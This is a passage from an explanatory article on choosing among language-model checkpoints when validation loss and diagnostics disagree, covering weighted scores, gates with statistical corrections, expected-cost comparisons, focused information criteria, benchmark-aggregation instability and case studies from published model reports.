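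## How to choose when loss and diagnostics disagree

Either loss or diagnostics can lead developers to the wrong model, so they need a rule for when the two disagree. Suppose a company is choosing one of four language models to answer customer messages. It also wants the model to flag the few messages that report a safety hazard. Rare-case recall is the share of these hazard reports that a model flags.

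| Model | Validation loss | Rare-case recall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.10 | 0.84 |
| B | 2.12 | 0.93 |
| C | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| D | 2.20 | 0.95 |

Each recall figure has a standard error of 0.015, about what a test with 290 hazard reports would give. Model A has the lowest loss and model D has the highest recall, but someone following some common selection rules would choose B or C.

### Weighted scores and the Pareto front

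A weighted score combines the two measures into one number, such as loss − w × recall, and the company chooses the model with the lowest score. That is A if w is below 0.22, B if it is between 0.22 and 1, C if it is between 1 and 7, and D if it is above 7. To set w, the company must know how much loss it would accept for better recall, but few people could say whether a percentage point of recall is worth 0.005 nats or 0.05. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) gives a similar example. Most people agree that a classifier's error matters more than its size, but it is hard to justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over 0.67 and 0.33.

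The company could avoid weights by finding the Pareto front and having a person choose from it. This assumes only that lower loss and higher recall are both good. It safely discards clearly worse candidates, such as a fifth model with a loss of 2.15 and a recall of 0.92, which B beats on both measures. But all four of the company's models are on the front, so the person would still have to choose among them.

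The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of a Japanese language model chose among checkpoints saved every 250 million tokens. They tested each checkpoint on finding entries in a long phone book and on general Japanese writing, then chose the one with the best balance between the two. Another team could reasonably prefer a different balance, and someone who already favours a checkpoint can usually find a reason to choose it.

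### A strict order of priorities

Developers can also rank the measures by importance and use each one only to break ties on those above it. If recall comes first, the company picks D, even though D's lead over C in recall is smaller than the standard error and its loss is 0.07 nats higher. Exact ties are rare, so loss would almost never affect the choice.

One solution is to treat models as tied if they are within some tolerance of the best score, and then choose the one with the lowest loss. With a tolerance of 0.015, C and D tie on recall, and C has the lower loss. With a tolerance of 0.03, B ties with them and has the lowest loss of the three. The tolerance is one more number to justify, and when there are several measures, even a small tolerance can have a large effect. *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) gives an example in which a small tolerance on the top priority can reduce the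 result on the last one from 1 to 1/2.

Ranking the criteria in a strict order makes most sense when developers can fix the less important property later. *Decision 1.0* (2026), which presents a family of models for classification and similar decisions, generally chose checkpoints by accuracy and used the quality of the probabilities to break ties. It then rescaled the probabilities, which can correct overconfidence without changing the model's decisions.

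### Gates followed by loss

A gate is a minimum score on the diagnostic, and we choose the model with the lowest loss among those that reach it. Model A falls below a gate of 0.90. The other three differ in recall by at most 0.02, which is within the noise because the standard error of that difference is about 0.021 if the models' errors are independent. We therefore choose B, which has the lowest loss of the three. Its recall is nine percentage points higher than A's, and its loss is only 0.02 nats higher.

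The choice is the same for any gate above 0.84 and up to 0.93. It is C with a gate at 0.935 and D with a gate at 0.945, and no model passes a gate at 0.96.

The gate so far ignores the error in measured recall, but B's true recall could be below 0.90. A stricter rule passes a model only if its measured recall minus 1.64 standard errors is at least 0.90. A model whose true recall is just under 0.90 would then pass about 5% of the time.

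| Standard error | Approximate number of hazard reports in the test | Models that pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 290 | B, C, D | B |
| 0.02 | 160 | C, D | C |
| 0.03 | 70 | D | D |
| 0.04 | 40 | None | None |

With a smaller test, the company has to accept a higher loss to be equally sure of meeting the minimum. A much larger test wouldn't change the choice of B, even if it proved that D's recall was higher, because recall above the gate doesn't count under the rule. Gates therefore suit properties with a real minimum. If a recall of 0.91 is only slightly more useful than 0.89, a gate at 0.90 exaggerates the difference.

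Testing several models also raises the chance that an inadequate one passes by luck. A simple correction for testing four models lowers the 5% limit to 1.25% for each model, which means subtracting 2.24 standard errors. That puts B at 0.896, just below the requirement, so the company picks C.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes methods that reject fewer good candidates. They test only candidates on the Pareto front and can test them in a planned order. For example, if the company had used separate data to fix the order D, C, B, A, it could have tested each model at the full 5% limit, stopping at the first failure, and B would have passed.

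The final comparison of losses is noisy too. If retraining with a new random seed typically changes the loss by 0.01 nats, B and C are effectively tied, and either is a reasonable choice.

### Expected cost in use

If the company can estimate what mistakes cost, it can choose the model with the lowest expected cost. Suppose it receives 10,000 messages a month, of which 100 report a hazard. A wrong answer to any of the other 9,900 costs $5 to fix, and in tests A, B, C and D get 4.0%, 4.2%, 4.3% and 5.0% of those messages wrong. The table shows the monthly cost of all mistakes.

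| Cost of missing a hazard | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $2,060 | $2,114 | $2,159 | $2,500 |
| $20 | $2,300 | $2,219 | $2,249 | $2,575 |
| $100 | $3,580 | $2,779 | $2,729 | $2,975 |
| $500 | $9,980 | $5,579 | $5,129 | $4,975 |

Each model is the cheapest in one row. The comparison doesn't use loss, because the company has measured the mistakes directly. But which model is cheapest depends on the price of each kind of mistake, how common hazard reports are, and whether error rates in use match those in the test. The recall estimates are also noisy. At $500 per missed hazard, one standard error of recall is worth $750 a month, much more than the $154 difference between C and D.

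### Choosing a model for one quantity

Statisticians have a related method for models that estimate a quantity, such as a patient's risk of disease. Claeskens and Hjort (2026), in *Focused Information Criteria*, review the focused information criterion (FIC), which they introduced in 2003. Instead of asking which model fits the data best overall, it asks which gives the most accurate estimate of the one quantity of interest. The expected squared error of an estimate is

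bias² + variance

where the bias is how far the estimate is from the truth on average, and the variance is how much it would change from one dataset to another. The method estimates both for each model and picks the model with the smallest sum.

The true bias is unknown, so the method usually estimates it by comparing each model with the widest one, which it assumes is correct. Squaring a noisy estimate of the bias gives too high a value on average, so the method subtracts a correction. With b for the estimated bias, t for the variance of that estimate and v for the variance of the model's own estimate, the score is

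FIC = max(b² − t, 0) + v

The best model can differ from one quantity to another because a model's bias can differ between them. Suppose a wide model has no bias for either of two patients' risks and a standard error of 4 percentage points, so its expected squared error is 16 for both. A simpler model has a standard error of 2. If its bias is 3 points for the first patient, its expected squared error is 9 + 4 = 13, which is lower than the wide model's. If its bias is 5 points for the second, its error is 25 + 4 = 29, and the wide model is better. *Model Selection via Focused Information Criteria for Complex Data* (2026) explains that a model that is not fully correct can still give better estimates if its bias is small enough, which here means below √(16 − 4), or about 3.5 points.

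Claeskens and Hjort apply the focused information criterion (FIC) to 691 people with type 1 diabetes, 134 of whom had moderate to severe retinopathy, an eye disease. Every model included the duration of diabetes and the presence of macular oedema, a swelling in the eye. Five other variables were optional, which gave 32 possible models. The Akaike information criterion, a common measure of overall fit that penalises extra parameters, selected the model that added pulse rate and protein in the urine. The model selected by FIC varied among four types of patient, all men with a high body-mass index and a high pulse rate.

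| Patient | Variables added by FIC's choice | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither oedema nor urine protein | Body-mass index | 13.3% |
| Urine protein only | Pulse rate, urine protein | 29.9% |
| Oedema only | Glycosylated haemoglobin (a measure of blood sugar) | 54.8% |
| Both | Pulse rate, urine protein | 77.5% |

For the patient with neither condition, the 32 models' estimates ranged from 9.5% to 19.7%, so the choice of model matters. But nobody knows these patients' true risks, so the example doesn't prove that FIC's choices were more accurate. FIC scores are also estimates with errors, which *Confidence Distributions for FIC scores* (2026) aims to measure.

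An overall criterion can do about as well when the model needs to be accurate for many people. Claeskens and Hjort also averaged the expected squared error over all 25 people in the study who had oedema but no urine protein. The best model had a typical error of 8.58 percentage points, and the model chosen by the Akaike criterion had a typical error of 8.59.

In *Rejoinder to the discussants*, Hjort and Claeskens (2003) replied to objections that other statisticians had published with the original work. Raftery and Zheng questioned the mathematical framework's assumption that the truth moves closer to the simplest model as the sample grows. Hjort and Claeskens answered that they don't believe this literally. The assumption keeps squared bias and variance at a similar size, so the formulas can weigh one against the other. The results are exact for averages in linear regression.

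Ishwaran and Rao wanted a method to find which variables truly have an effect. Hjort and Claeskens replied that this is a different aim from accurate estimation. The true set of variables need not give the most accurate estimate, because including a variable with a tiny effect can add more noise than it removes in bias.

In their reply, Hjort and Claeskens accepted some of the other points. They derived a version of the score for predictions averaged over many people, which several discussants had wanted. They also showed how to add the cost of collecting a variable to the score, because Cook and Li had noted that accuracy isn't the only consideration when a variable is expensive to collect. Shen and Dougherty warned that the theory might not hold for models with many parameters, and Hjort and Claeskens agreed that this needed more work.

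That last limitation matters most for neural networks. In their 2026 review, Claeskens and Hjort still list machine learning as a subject for future research. A developer can't simply apply their formulas to a large language model, but can follow the same principle by measuring error on the quantity of interest in held-out data.

### Combining many benchmarks

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) shows that when a developer combines many diagnostics into one ranking, the ranking can depend on details that shouldn't matter.

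Some benchmark collections rank models by how often each one beats another. In one example, Zhang and Hardt compare three models, here called P, Q and R, on nine tasks, then add a fourth, S.

| Number of tasks | Order without S | Order with S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Without model S, models P and Q tie with 10 wins each. Adding S gives Q 19 wins and P 16, although P, Q and R stay in the same order on every task. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, implies that if a method of combining rankings works for any set of rankings and preserves any order that is the same on every task, then either one task alone determines the combined ranking or adding a model can change the order of the others.

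Averaging scores has a different problem, because tasks where the models' scores differ more have more influence on the ranking. Suppose model X scores 90% and 60% on two yes-or-no tests, while Y scores 80% and 68%. X has the higher average, 75% against 74%. If someone replaces half the answers in the first test's key with random ones, the expected scores on that test fall to 70% for X and 65% for Y. X is still better on that test, but Y now has the higher expected average, 66.5% against 65%.

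Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes of these two kinds in 18 collections of benchmarks. A collection's overall ranking was easier to disturb when the best models differed more from task to task. The correlation was 0.96 for collections that average scores and 0.61 for those that count wins. In OpenLLM, whose tasks vary widely, one model could move by 86% of the length of the ranking. The largest move in SuperGLUE, where the tasks are more alike, was 33%.

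These are worst cases, and the search could randomise nearly all the answers on some tasks, so ordinary changes should do less damage. Still, a combined ranking is most stable when the tasks agree, and then it adds little to the ranking from any single task. If the tasks disagree, a developer who needs particular abilities should look at the scores for those abilities separately.

### How developers have chosen

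In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 examples for 16 epochs. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but further training improved both human ratings and the score from a reward model. The researchers therefore chose the fine-tuned model by its reward-model score on validation prompts rather than by validation loss.

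They also had evidence that this score reflected what people wanted. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the preferences of people whose ratings weren't in the training data. The original raters agreed with each other only slightly more often, 73% of the time. But the next stage of training also used a reward model, so a flaw in it could have affected both the choice of model and that training.

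In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs. Perplexity rose as the answers improved, so they picked checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts. Fifty prompts are enough to detect large differences between checkpoints but not small ones. If 80% of a checkpoint's answers are good, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. Choosing by hand also gives other teams no exact rule to follow.

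Other developers have combined automatic scores with human judgment, or kept using loss. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) shortlisted four checkpoints with high rewards, then chose one by its win rate against the original model and by reading its answers. *HelpSteer3* (2025) chose a reward model by its lowest validation loss, at step 80 of 94. Loss was a sensible criterion there because the checkpoints came from one run and the loss measured how well the model did its job of predicting people's preferences.

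More recent reports describe their selection rules in greater detail. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, tested every checkpoint on the same held-out questions and selected the most accurate, which prevented the researchers from choosing one by hand. But the judge that graded these answers had also provided the reward in training, so the test could easily miss any fault in the judge.

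*Paritok-4B* (2026), a model that shortens text for coding agents, shows how testing on real traffic can change which checkpoint is chosen. Its developers didn't use loss to decide when to stop training, because it measured only how closely the model matched one reference answer. They tested the last five checkpoints on 100 held-out examples and then on real traffic. They released the checkpoint from step 2,000, the only one to pass all four real-traffic tests. They acknowledge that someone using only the published scores would choose step 2,200. Four tests are few, but the final checkpoint, which matched the reference text best, had a clear fault. In one test, it shortened text more at a setting meant to shorten it less.

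In *Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) describe how they chose the design of a Tamil language model. Before training small test models, they decided to replace the standard transformer only if another design had at least as low a loss on held-out Tamil and was more efficient on long texts. One alternative matched the transformer after 25,000 steps but was clearly behind after 75,000, with a loss of 7.278 against 7.003, so they kept the transformer.

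They also set gates for the chat model in advance. No checkpoint passed them all, so they waived one and disclosed this. They then used an AI judge to compare the checkpoint they chose with two earlier candidates on 100 new prompts. The chosen checkpoint beat the version from their public preview by a net 30 percentage points (95% interval 14.5 to 45.0), but led the other candidate by only 3 points (−12.5 to 18.5). Their rule required a clear lead over both, and they report that their choice didn't meet it.

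The disclosure lets readers take the waiver into account, but developers can avoid the problem by deciding beforehand what to do if no model passes, such as training longer or keeping the model already in use.

### When a diagnostic should overrule the loss

A diagnostic should take priority over the loss if it meets four conditions. First, it must measure what the model is for, as recall does in Symphonym. For the company with the four models, rare-case recall meets this condition if flagging hazards is an essential part of the job. A general reasoning benchmark probably wouldn't, even if it showed a larger difference between the models.

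The developer must also have named the diagnostic, and any gate, before seeing the results. Otherwise the company could get B, C or D by moving the gate between 0.90 and 0.945. Even if another checkpoint later looks better on some other measure, the one the rule picked may have other strengths. In one run, Ibrahim and colleagues found a calibration error of 2.6% at the checkpoint their loss rule had picked and 7.9% at a later one. A developer who discovers a promising diagnostic too late can still use it, but should first test it on new data.

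Choosing a model by a diagnostic instead of loss requires knowing the diagnostic's noise, and the difference between the models must be clearly larger than that noise. B's lead over A in recall is about four times the standard error of the difference, so it is good evidence against A. D's lead over C is less than half its standard error, so it doesn't justify accepting D's higher loss.

Finally, for a diagnostic to outweigh loss, someone must have checked it against a known answer or real use. InstructGPT's reward model and the energy-conservation test for force fields both passed such a check. SCR, the diagnostic for sparse autoencoders, failed Chanin's check, so a high SCR score shouldn't outweigh a worse loss.

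An obvious malfunction doesn't have to meet all these conditions. A developer can reject a model that never moves the robot's arm, or one that shortens text more when the user asks it to shorten less, without having planned a test for that fault.
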